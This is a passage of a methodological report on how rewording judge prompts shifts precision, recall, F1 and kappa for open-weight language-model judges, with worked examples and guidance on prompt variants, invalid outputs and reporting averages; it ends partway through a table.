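# How judge prompt wording changes scores for open-weight language model judges, and how to report averages over several prompts

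## Judges, prompts, runs and scores

A language model judge is a language model that labels, rates or compares texts, usually ones written by another model. Researchers and companies use judges instead of human annotators because judges are fast and cheap. The judge receives an instruction, called the judge prompt, and the text or pair of texts to be judged, called the item. A short program then reads a label, called the verdict, from the judge's answer.

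To check whether the judge's verdicts are reliable, an evaluator runs it on items that already have a gold label, usually from a human, and scores the verdicts against the labels. Rewording the judge prompt changes this score, which can also vary slightly between runs when nothing has changed.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge prompt can be as short as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only," followed by the statement. This example comes from *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how consistent verdicts remain when prompts are reworded. Other prompts in the same collection ask the judge to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, or to choose the better of two responses to a question. Yes/no labels, ratings and pairwise choices are the three common formats. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) instead classifies judging by the number of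 texts shown, as pointwise (one text), pairwise (two) or listwise (a whole list), so yes/no labels and ratings are both pointwise.

The format limits what a judge can express. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges, including the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, score the same 15,406 answers in several formats. On a 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five, which made the scale equivalent to one with about 7 to 12 evenly used levels. With a yes/no verdict, the top answer tied with another on 77–78% of the questions. Switching format is therefore a bigger change than rewording a sentence, and if a comparison does both at once, their effects cannot be separated.

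Precision and recall need a yes/no decision, so ratings must first be converted with a cut-off. In one analysis, Bellibatlu and colleagues count ratings of 4 and 5 as high and anything below as low. The cut-off is then as much a part of the measurement as the prompt is. Precision and recall fit pairwise choices less well, because "A" is only a position on the page. The usual measure for pairwise choices is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label.

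Sometimes a judge gives no verdict, because it writes a paragraph where the prompt asked for one word, or declines to answer. These invalid outputs do not fit into the counts below, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to count them as errors or exclude them. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who measure agreement between two wordings, count malformed answers as disagreements but exclude refusals that the provider has flagged. The choice matters most when one wording produces many more invalid outputs than another.

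### What open weights allow

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. An evaluator can save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and use the same copy a year later. With a hosted model, the evaluator is less sure which version is answering. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the alias "jev-latest" for requests to a hosted model called Jev, and did not log which version answered in the main runs. Only a separate stability study on the same day recorded the version, across 2,250 requests.

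Researchers who run the model themselves also control decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into words. The main settings are the temperature, which governs how often the model departs from its most probable next word, and the random seed. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) ran four open-weight judges with the serving program vLLM and used one fixed seed throughout. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which studied models in general rather than judges, used three seeds for its open-weight models but could not set one for GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface had no seed parameter. Repeated runs on one's own machine take only computing time, so it is realistic to collect enough of them.

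Whoever serves the model has all of this, but a researcher who uses an open-weight judge through a hosting company loses much of it. Most of the open-weight evidence in *JudgeSense* comes from judges used this way, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected an undocumented checkpoint update by checking against an independent host.

An open-weight model can give different answers to the same prompt. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next word, because small differences in how the server computes a request can change the answer. On the coherence task in *JudgeSense*, at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same rating to an unchanged prompt every time, while Qwen3-8B did so for only 73% of items. Answers can also vary when the model is served locally. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle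 physics software and not as judges, ran ten locally served models five times with the same prompts and settings. Of 280 combinations of model and task, 49 switched between pass and fail at least once, although the average scores barely changed.

A judge may also give invalid outputs. In *JudgeSense*, Qwen3-8B gave malformed answers to 11% of the pairwise preference prompts, while Qwen3-32B gave none. A judge that repeats its answers exactly can still be wrong about every item. On the coherence task, only six of the 25 proprietary and open-weight judges matched the human rating on more than 40% of items, compared with the 35% that a judge would match by answering "4" every time.

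### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose a judge looks for safety violations, and "violation" is the positive class. A true positive (TP) is a violation that the judge flags, and a false negative (FN) is a violation that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it does not flag. Every score below is calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

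*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. Judge A has 63 true positives, 133 false positives, 20 false negatives and 784 true negatives. Judge B's counts, in the same order, are 47, 69, 36 and 848. The kappa values in the table follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.32 | 0.41 |
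| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | ½ [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)] | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the judge lets through. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R). It is low if either one is low, and it does not depend on the number of true negatives.

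Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, calculated by treating each class in turn as positive. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two can differ by as much as 0.5, so anyone who reports macro-F1 should include the formula.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. In the formula, p_o is the observed share of items on which judge and gold label agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random, at its own usual rates. Judge A flags 19.6% of the items and the gold labels mark 8.3%, so p_e is 0.196 × 0.083 + 0.804 × 0.917, or about 0.754. Observed agreement is 0.847, which gives a kappa of 0.38. A judge that never flagged anything would be right on 91.7% of these items but have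 a kappa of zero. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges because it measures consistency between two raters, while here the gold labels are supposed to be the truth. Their objection seems right when the gold labels are reliable. Kappa is better suited to comparing a run with its repeat, where neither set of labels is assumed to be correct.

The positive class needs to be stated every time, because the same verdicts would give judge A a precision of 0.98 rather than 0.32 if "harmless" were positive.

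Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of items that belong to the positive class. With recall r, specificity s and prevalence π,

precision = rπ / [rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)].

The second term in the denominator is the number of false alarms. When violations are rare, most items are harmless, and even a low error rate on them can produce more false alarms than true positives. If the same two judges score a set of 500 violations and 500 harmless items with the same recall and specificity as before, Judge A's precision rises from 0.32 to 0.84 and its F1 from 0.45 to 0.80. Judge B's F1 rises only to 0.69. B had the higher F1 on the original set, but A has the higher F1 on the balanced one, even though neither judge has changed.

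Recall and specificity do not depend on prevalence, because each is calculated within a single class. (The introduction of *Balanced Accuracy* lists recall among the measures that depend on prevalence, but its later derivation correctly treats recall as independent of it.) Both still depend on the items themselves. For example, recall will be lower on a set with subtler violations, whatever the prevalence.

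Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, which is 0.81 for judge A and 0.75 for judge B. They base their argument on the use of judges to compare systems' violation rates. The difference a judge measures between two systems is, on average, the true difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1. That factor is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B, so a true gap of ten points is measured as about six or five. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the same relation and show that the raw share of answers a judge accepts is also biased. A judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones overestimates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it for any system above 75%. Balanced accuracy weighs both kinds of error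 equally, though, so a team that pays a person to check every flagged item may reasonably prefer judge B.

### Why one judge gets different scores

At least four things can move a judge's score while the model stays the same.

- The items. Another sample of 1,000 would contain other violations, some of them easier to spot. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, treats this as the dominant source of uncertainty in benchmark scores. It also points out that rerunning a model with new seeds cannot reveal it, because the items stay fixed.
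- The wording of the judge prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put ten questions to two proprietary judges, 20 times each, under two prompts meant to be equivalent. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question.
- The order of the candidates, in pairwise judging. Gondara and colleagues swapped the order of 500 pairs, with verdicts on a scale from −2 to +2. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B favoured whichever response came first by 0.89 points, and Qwen3.5-9B favoured the one that came second by 0.33. When both responses were the same text, Nemotron called a tie only 42% of the time.
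- Chance in each call, a call being one query about one item. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) ran an identical prompt twice on a panel with Claude and GPT judges, both proprietary, and the panel's decision changed on 6 of 138 tasks.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt variants and repeats as random draws, so averaging over more of them shrinks their contribution to the error. Averaging over more draws doesn't remove the effect of the chosen model, temperature or scoring method. A thousand more items scored at temperature 1 don't show what the scores would be at temperature 0, so the evaluator needs to report these choices alongside the score. Candidate order is easier to handle, because the evaluator can balance it by showing every pair in both orders.

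Papers use terms such as "run-to-run variance" inconsistently. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, the term refers to variation between runs with identical prompts and different seeds. *Brittlebench* (2026) also uses "run-to-run variability" only for variation with the item and prompt fixed. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), however, each seed also picks a new sample of items and a new wording of the input, and run-to-run variance includes the effects of these changes. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compares passes under two different prompts and describes the result as "prompt-induced randomness". A small run-to-run variance measured as in *Jais 3* therefore doesn't show that scores would stay stable if the prompt were reworded.

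In this report, a run is one pass over all items with one judge, one prompt and one set of settings. A repeat is another run with nothing changed except the random seed, which is new if the judge samples its answers. Run-to-run variation means only the differences among repeats. Test-retest disagreement is the share of items whose verdict changes between a run and its repeat. The prompt effect is the change due to wording beyond what repeats alone produce. The swing is the highest score minus the lowest across the prompt variants tested.

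### Standard deviation, standard error and the bootstrap

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. *Jais 3* reports it for three runs per benchmark. It is as high as 4.2 points on the least stable benchmark and averages 0.2 points or less on several of the larger ones. Adding runs does not systematically reduce it, because it describes the spread of individual runs.

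The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value across repeated samples. For the mean of n independent values it is the standard deviation divided by √n, and for a share p it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Judge A's recall of 0.76 is based only on the 83 violations, not the other 917 items, so its standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 83), or about 0.047. A 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 0.67 to 0.85. Dividing the standard deviation of three repeats by √3 also gives a standard error, but it covers chance variation in the calls and leaves out the choice of items.

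The standard error of F1 has no comparably simple formula, but the bootstrap can estimate it. The evaluator draws items at random from the existing set, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the old, so some items may appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator computes F1 on the new set and repeats the process, perhaps 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the 2,000 results estimates the standard error, and the range containing the middle 95% of them serves as a 95% confidence interval.

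When an evaluator resamples items that a judge saw in both candidate orders or under several prompts, each item's verdicts must stay together because they are not independent pieces of evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole items for this reason. Their items are also related to one another, since the 250 relevance items come from only 50 search topics. When they resampled whole topics and source documents instead, no interval for their pooled results widened by more than 0.002, but intervals could widen more for a set whose items are more closely related.

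## Writing prompt variants that ask the same question

An evaluator needs several prompt variants to measure how much a judge's score depends on wording. Prompt variants are judge prompts that ask for the same decision in different words or layout. If two prompts ask for different decisions, even a perfect judge should give different verdicts, so comparing them doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

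### The procedure

1. Fix the criterion and the label set. For example: "A statement is correct if it contains no factual error, however small. Labels: YES, NO." Borderline cases need a rule at this point, or each wording may lead the judge to settle them differently.
2. Choose the features that may vary. The usual candidates are synonyms, the role description ("You are a fact-checker"), the order of the instructions and the output format.
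3. Write each variant from the fixed criterion. Paraphrasing a paraphrase lets the meaning drift.
4. Check that the variants are equivalent, and rewrite or discard any that are not.
5. Freeze the prompts before scoring anything, together with the parser (the program that reads the verdicts) and the rule for invalid outputs.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives much the same advice to researchers who use language models to rate language learners' writing. They should start with the rubric, vary only prompt features that are irrelevant to it, and have two experts confirm that the prompts are equivalent before data collection. The tutorial uses simulated data, so it offers guidance on good practice but no evidence about real judges.

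Some role descriptions change the criterion. "You are a fact-checker" probably doesn't, but "You are a strict examiner" calls for a higher standard. Otherwise, there is little reason to think that some features are safer to vary than others. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) sorted its variants by six kinds of surface difference, including role, sentence structure and output instructions. Across one proprietary judge, GPT-4o, and four open-weight ones, no kind of difference consistently went with higher or lower agreement. A set of variants should therefore differ in several features. Changing one feature at a time shows which of them matters, but takes more prompts to cover the same range of differences.

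Freezing the prompt variants before scoring keeps an evaluator from dropping one because its scores look odd, which would remove the effect under study. A trial run on separate items can catch faults before the freeze. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, verify their judge prompt with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if any character in the file changes.

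If each item will be judged under only some of the variants, the evaluator also has to decide which variants each item gets. An earlier build of *JudgeSense* rotated its prompt pairs in step with the alternation of true and false statements. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the choice of prompts therefore predicted the right answer, and that two templates had a 75/25 split of labels. A judge that always gave the same answer would have seemed to favour one template. The team now assigns the pairs at random, balanced by label. A crossed design, in which every judge sees every item under every variant, avoids the problem.

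### Paraphrase, format change and criterion change

Suppose the original prompt is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."

| Change | Example | Should a perfect judge's verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." | No |
| Format change | "Is this statement factually correct? Reply in JSON, with YES or NO in the field 'verdict'." | No |
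| Criterion change | "Is this statement factually correct and backed by a source? Answer YES or NO only." | Yes, for correct statements without a source |

Here, a format change alters only how the judge writes its labels and keeps the labels themselves the same. Switching from yes/no to a 0–100 scale replaces the labels, so it creates a different measurement rather than a prompt variant.

Format can change scores a lot even when the labels stay fixed. Keeman and Keeman fine-tuned an open-weight Gemma model to return six ratings and a yes/no crisis flag as JSON. Their first version put the flag last and left it out on nearly every item, and the flag's agreement with the target labels fell from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.03. In the second version they moved the flag earlier, and kappa rose to 0.84, though they also retrained the model, so the move may not account for the whole difference. In *PRIMEAPE*,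 a benchmark of pairwise verdicts in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared judging five criteria in one call with judging each in its own call. Separate calls made little difference on average when the prompt asked only for verdicts, but they lowered macro-F1 for all 12 open-weight and proprietary judges when it also asked for a written rationale. Format variants are therefore best reported separately from paraphrases.

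Changes to the criterion can be hard to spot. In one pair of prompts that Subasic and colleagues present as equivalent, the first asks "Is the response understandable?" and the second asks "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" A clumsy response that makes sense only on a second reading is understandable but not easy to comprehend, so a judge could arguably be right to answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

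Kishore treats a prompt with an added criterion as a different instrument. Counting such a prompt as a paraphrase overstates the effect of wording. Suppose an evaluator uses one prompt to ask whether a statement is free of errors and another to ask whether it is free of serious errors. If ten of 100 statements contain only a trivial slip, such as a date that is wrong by a day, a perfect judge will change its verdict on those ten. If the evaluator took the prompts for paraphrases, they would report 10% disagreement due to wording, when the true figure is zero.

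Variants can also be too similar. If five variants differ only in whether they say "answer", "reply" or "respond", their scores will probably be close together. The small swing may look like robustness, but it describes only those five prompts. Another team working from the same criterion might have put the question after the text, added a role and used two sentences instead of one. The variants should cover the range of prompts that competent evaluators might write. One way to get that range is to have several people draft prompts independently from the written criterion.

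### Checking equivalence

A program can find some faults from the text of the prompts alone. *JudgeSense* has 20 templates, five for each of its four tasks, and Bellibatlu and colleagues run an automatic audit of four properties on them:

- Label space: both templates in a pair request the same set of answers.
- Polarity: no template reverses what an answer means.
- Construct: each template names the quality that its task is about, such as coherence.
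- Non-triviality: no pair is a near-duplicate.

The polarity rule comes from a mistake in the first version of the benchmark. One factuality template asked "Does this response contain factual errors?", so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO, while for the other four it was YES. A judge that answered both kinds correctly gave opposite labels and was scored as inconsistent. Of the nine judges, five proprietary and four open-weight, eight changed their answer on about 37% of the factuality pairs. After a correction for the inverted template, those eight were consistent on every pair. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn the data behind these figures, but they still hold that a disagreement rate nearly the same for every model must come from the benchmark, which is the inference that revealed the mistake.

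In the first version, GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary model, checked all 500 prompt pairs for equivalence and approved 494, including at least 32 that involved the inverted template. Those 32 approvals were right in a loose sense, because both prompts are about factual accuracy. A useful check has to compare what each label means under each prompt, for example by having the checker state which label an accurate response should get.

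An evaluator can keep an inverted template by converting its answers before comparing them, but the comparison then also tests whether the judge can handle a reversed question, which Bellibatlu and colleagues regard as a matter of comprehension. They concede that leaving out such templates can only make judges look more consistent, because inverted pairs are among the hardest.

Similarity scores are a weaker check. Subasic and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a proprietary model, write four rewordings of each original prompt. A program that compares sentence meanings gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.93, while their word overlap was only 0.38, as one would hope for in rewordings. But pairs with higher similarity did not produce more consistent verdicts (the correlation was −0.11 and not significant). This shows that a score above 0.9 guarantees very little. It doesn't prove that the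 measure is useless, because nearly all the prompts had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, which left little variation to correlate with consistency. Such a program would probably also rate "free of errors" and "free of serious errors" as very similar.

People can judge equivalence more directly. Subasic and colleagues showed each pair of prompts to three annotators, who rated whether the two required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, and the annotators agreed well (kappa 0.78). They read this as high equivalence, but it could also mean that some pairs fell short, and an average doesn't show which ones. It would be safer to set a minimum rating for each pair in advance and discard the pairs below it.

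Another option is to have people rate examples using the variants. In the same study, ten annotators rated 650 examples under the reworded instructions, and their ratings were identical 78% of the time. This figure mixes the effect of wording with ordinary disagreement between people. A cleaner test would have the same person label a sample under two variants some days apart, then compare how much their labels change with how much they change when the person uses one variant twice.

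No person or model rated the 40 template pairs in the current release of *JudgeSense* for equivalence. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their audit cannot establish that a competent reader would take two wordings as the same question. They say they assume equivalence, and they print all the templates so that readers can decide. Most pairs look equivalent. The doubtful cases involve words such as "stronger", which one preference template uses where another has "better". A reader might take "stronger" to be about the quality of the argument.

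### Invalid outputs

Suppose a test set has 100 positive items. The judge correctly identifies 60, misses 20 and gives unparsable answers for the other 20. If the evaluator drops the unparsable answers, recall is 60/80, or 0.75. If the evaluator counts them as errors, recall is 60/100, or 0.60. If the judge had given a readable verdict every time, recall could have been anything from 0.60 to 0.80.

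Now suppose that with a second wording, the same judge catches 75 items, misses 25 and produces no invalid outputs. Its recall is 0.75 under either rule. An evaluator who drops invalid outputs will find no prompt effect, while one who counts them as errors will find a difference of 15 percentage points. Both results are correct. Dropping invalid outputs measures how well the judge discriminates when it answers, and counting them as errors measures what a user of the whole system would get.

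"Count as an error" is ambiguous for precision. Suppose the judge in the first example also flags 30 harmless items and gives unparsable answers on 50 other harmless items. An unparsable answer flags nothing, so the natural reading leaves precision at 60/90, or 0.67, and F1 at 0.63. Treating those 50 answers as false positives would cut precision to 0.43 and F1 to 0.50. Dropping every invalid output gives an F1 of 0.71. The rule therefore has to specify how to count invalid outputs in each class.

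Papers differ in how they handle invalid verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues count them as errors in macro-F1 and also report the share of valid verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a similar rule. It does not repair invalid outputs or rerun them for a better answer, and it reports accuracy on valid outputs only as a diagnostic. It allows up to three attempts for requests that fail in transit. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) logs answers without a readable score and then excludes them. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) retried missing verdicts twice and excluded those that were still missing. About 3.3% of its main calls still failed after the retries, often on the longest texts, where some judges cut their answers short or produced broken JSON. Excluding these calls therefore does not remove items at random.

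For a study of wording, the better default is to count invalid outputs as errors and also report the valid-only score and the invalid rate for each variant. Retrying until an answer parses hides part of the effect of wording, because it gives extra attempts to the prompts that the judge handles badly. An evaluator who runs the model can also restrict decoding to the permitted labels. This removes most invalid outputs but changes the procedure, so it has to apply to every variant.

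Evaluators should count refusals separately, because rewording a prompt can change whether a judge answers. On *JudgeSense*'s relevance task, which uses medical texts, the proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

Invalid outputs are especially common among small open-weight judges. Keeman and Keeman screened seven open-weight models on a long prompt that asked them to rate the psychological safety of chatbot replies, giving their reasoning first and then JSON. Six failed. For three of them, the parser recovered verdicts for only 22% of items (Llama-3.1-8B), 47% (Mistral-Nemo) and 56% (Gemma-2-9B). The other three, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, wrote clean JSON but rated almost everything 4 or 5. They caught at most 2% of the failures flagged by the reference, which was the average of three proprietary judges, not human labels.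 Only Gemma-4-26B both followed the format and used the low end of the scale, but it caught only 31% of those failures. A judge therefore needs a high rate of valid outputs, but that rate doesn't show that it can tell good replies from bad ones.

These rates depend on both the model and the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, with 22% in that screen, gave valid verdicts 74% of the time in *PRIMEAPE*. Qwen2.5-7B reached 73% and Phi-4-mini 63%, compared with 95% for Qwen3-32B and 99% for Llama-3.3-70B. The *PRIMEAPE* figures average over seven languages, including Yoruba and Urdu, so they may be too low for English. How the model is served also matters. When Keeman and Keeman compressed their fine-tuned judge to roughly four bits per parameter, about 16% of its outputs broke off early, while at eight bits 99.7% were clean.

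Changing the prompt can also change the invalid rate of a single judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) ran the open-weight Devstral Small 2 locally under a neutral and a strict criterion. The parser accepted only a bare JSON object and rejected 188 of 306 answers under the neutral criterion but 23 of 306 under the strict one. All the rejected answers were JSON wrapped in Markdown code marks. These marks were not stripped afterwards, in keeping with the study's declared rule. That was right once the rule was frozen, but a trial run on a few dozen items would have revealed the problem in time to write a better parser.

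Firm instructions about the output format help, and all variants should be equally firm. Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that two of the relevance templates in their audit do not restrict the judge to a single-word answer. On that task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave malformed answers to 33% of the prompts on one side of the pairs and 12% on the other, so they do not treat the difference in its verdicts as evidence about the effect of wording.

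A faulty parser can also return valid-looking verdicts that are wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the first batch of verdicts on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's trivia answers contained 190 CORRECT and no INCORRECT. The parser had searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT". The bug was noticed because the count was implausible for such a small model. An evaluator should check the count of each label under each variant before calculating any score, and keep the raw outputs so that a corrected parser can be run on them.

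### How much sensitivity comes from answer matching

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from rigid scoring. They studied models that answer questions, not judges. They tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary ones on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. They scored the answers with each benchmark's conventional method, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or extracting the answer with a fixed pattern, and again with a proprietary judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether each answer matched the reference answer.

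On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the open-weight Gemma-2-9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open-weight models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means an identical order. On MATH, where conventional scoring can recognise equivalent formulas, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method, which fits the argument that careful matching removes the problem.

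The improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Single answers can also change even when averages are stable. For each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. At least one template changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions overall and 48% on GPQA Diamond.

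Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this leaves the judge's own sensitivity unmeasured. Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts for the models under test, but never the judge's. They repeated the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly identical results. This shows that two proprietary judges agree on that task, but not that either would be stable if its prompt were reworded. Their judges also compared answers with a reference, which requires much less interpretation than rating coherence. Their result is therefore not evidence that an open-weight judge would be stable when it works without a reference.

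The two positions are compatible, and the argument about rigid matching also applies to judges. The parser that extracts a judge's verdict is an answer matcher, and it can make a harmless difference in layout look like a change of judgement. After the main analysis with the frozen parser, an evaluator can re-parse the saved outputs with a more tolerant parser. Any part of the swing that disappears came from the format of the answers.

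## How much wording moves precision, recall and F1

A new wording can make a judge stricter or more lenient without changing how well it tells good texts from bad ones. If the judge is looking for violations, a stricter wording makes it catch more of them, which raises recall, but also flag more harmless texts, which usually lowers precision. F1 combines precision and recall, so it may hardly change even when both change a lot.

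### How strictness trades precision against recall

Suppose a judge labels the same 1,000 items, 200 of them violations, under three prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | TP | FP | FN | Items flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 80 | 40 | 240 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| B | 120 | 20 | 80 | 140 | 0.857 | 0.600 | 0.706 |
| C | 180 | 220 | 20 | 400 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 0.600 |

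The judge is more lenient under prompt B than under A, with precision 19 points higher and recall 20 points lower, but F1 differs by only 2 points. A team that compared only F1 might treat the two prompts as interchangeable, although under B the judge misses twice as many violations and raises a quarter as many false alarms. The judge is much stricter under prompt C. It catches 180 of the 200 violations, but more than half of its flags are wrong, and F1 drops to 0.60.

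F1 reacts so differently to B and C because the effect of extra flags depends on how many of them are correct. F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of items flagged and the number that are truly positive. When a new wording adds flags, F1 therefore rises only if the share of added flags that are correct is more than half the old F1. Going from B to A adds 100 flags, of which 40 are correct. That share, 0.40, is slightly above half of B's F1 (0.353), so F1 rises a little. Going from A to C adds 160 flags, of which only 20 are correct, and that share, 0.125, is far below half of A's F1. Near the level of strictness that gives the best F1, the share of extra flags that are correct is about equal to this threshold, so a judge can become noticeably stricter or more lenient with little change in F1.

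The direction of the trade-off between precision and recall depends on which class is positive. Here the positive class is "violation", so a stricter judge has higher recall. If the positive class is "correct", a stricter judge accepts fewer answers, so its recall falls and its precision usually rises.

Wording can also make a judge worse at separating violations from harmless texts. Recall and specificity help distinguish this from a change in strictness, which on its own moves them in opposite directions. From A to C, for example, recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.725. If both fall, the judge has become worse at the task.

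*SLMJury* (2026) found such shifts in real judges. It tested small open-weight judges on whether solutions were correct, using six personas, which are role descriptions in the prompt. The lenient persona included instructions to "give partial credit" and not to penalise minor errors. With it, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 10.20% because the model began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. With the strict persona, Phi-4-mini's score fell by 11.91% when its answers could run to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model revised verdicts that had been right and rejected correct solutions. With a limit of ten tokens, the strict persona made almost no difference.

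Telling a judge to overlook minor errors changes the criterion, so Llama-3.1-8B was partly following its instructions. The personas had little effect on stronger judges in the same study. Qwen3-14B varied by 0.08% across all six personas and Phi-4 by 0.55%. However, the Phi-4 figure comes from the ten-token setting, where Phi-4-mini also ignored the strict persona.

Prompt wording can also change how strict a judge is while accuracy stays high. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs, and accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%. But the leniency rate, which measures how much judges lean towards accepting answers, fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. More detail almost always made judges stricter. These figures pool all the judges in the study, so they are not specific to open-weight ones.

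*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the judges it tested, both open-weight and proprietary, tended to accept answers when uncertain. Longer instructions barely changed how well the proprietary GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B agreed with humans, but they lowered agreement for weaker judges.

### Precision and recall for three open-weight judges

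Few studies give precision and recall separately for open-weight judges under several prompts. Most report a single score, such as accuracy, F1 or kappa, which isn't enough to calculate either. Others, such as the HarmBench study in "Deciding whether two judges or systems differ", have no gold labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, University of Helsinki, 2026) is a useful exception. It gives the false positives and false negatives for each judge and prompt, from which precision and recall can be calculated.

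They took 300 questions from three question-answering datasets and had three open-weight models answer each one. A human annotator labelled the 900 answers and found hallucinations, meaning false or contradicted claims, in 401. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81). Seven judges received each question with a short reference answer and the model's answer. Three of the judges were open-weight models that the team ran locally: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

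Each judge worked under three prompts:

- p1 defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support.
- p2 counts only claims that contradict the reference or the answer itself, or that get a specific detail wrong. It states that a correct detail missing from the reference is not a hallucination.
- p3 keeps p2's definition and adds a rule for questions whose reference answer is itself a refusal, such as "I have no comment".

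Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris". The answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" contains a hallucination under p1, because the reference doesn't mention the river, but not under p2. Moving from p1 to p2 therefore changes the criterion and is not a paraphrase. The human labels follow p2's criterion, so a judge that followed p1 perfectly would still lose points.

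The table pools the answers of all three models. "Hallucination" is the positive class, and the human annotator flagged 45% of the answers.

| Judge | Prompt | Answers flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | p1 | 58% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | p2 | 35% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | p3 | 42% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
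| Qwen2.5-7B | p1 | 70% | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | p2 | 42% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | p3 | 52% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | p1 | 57% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
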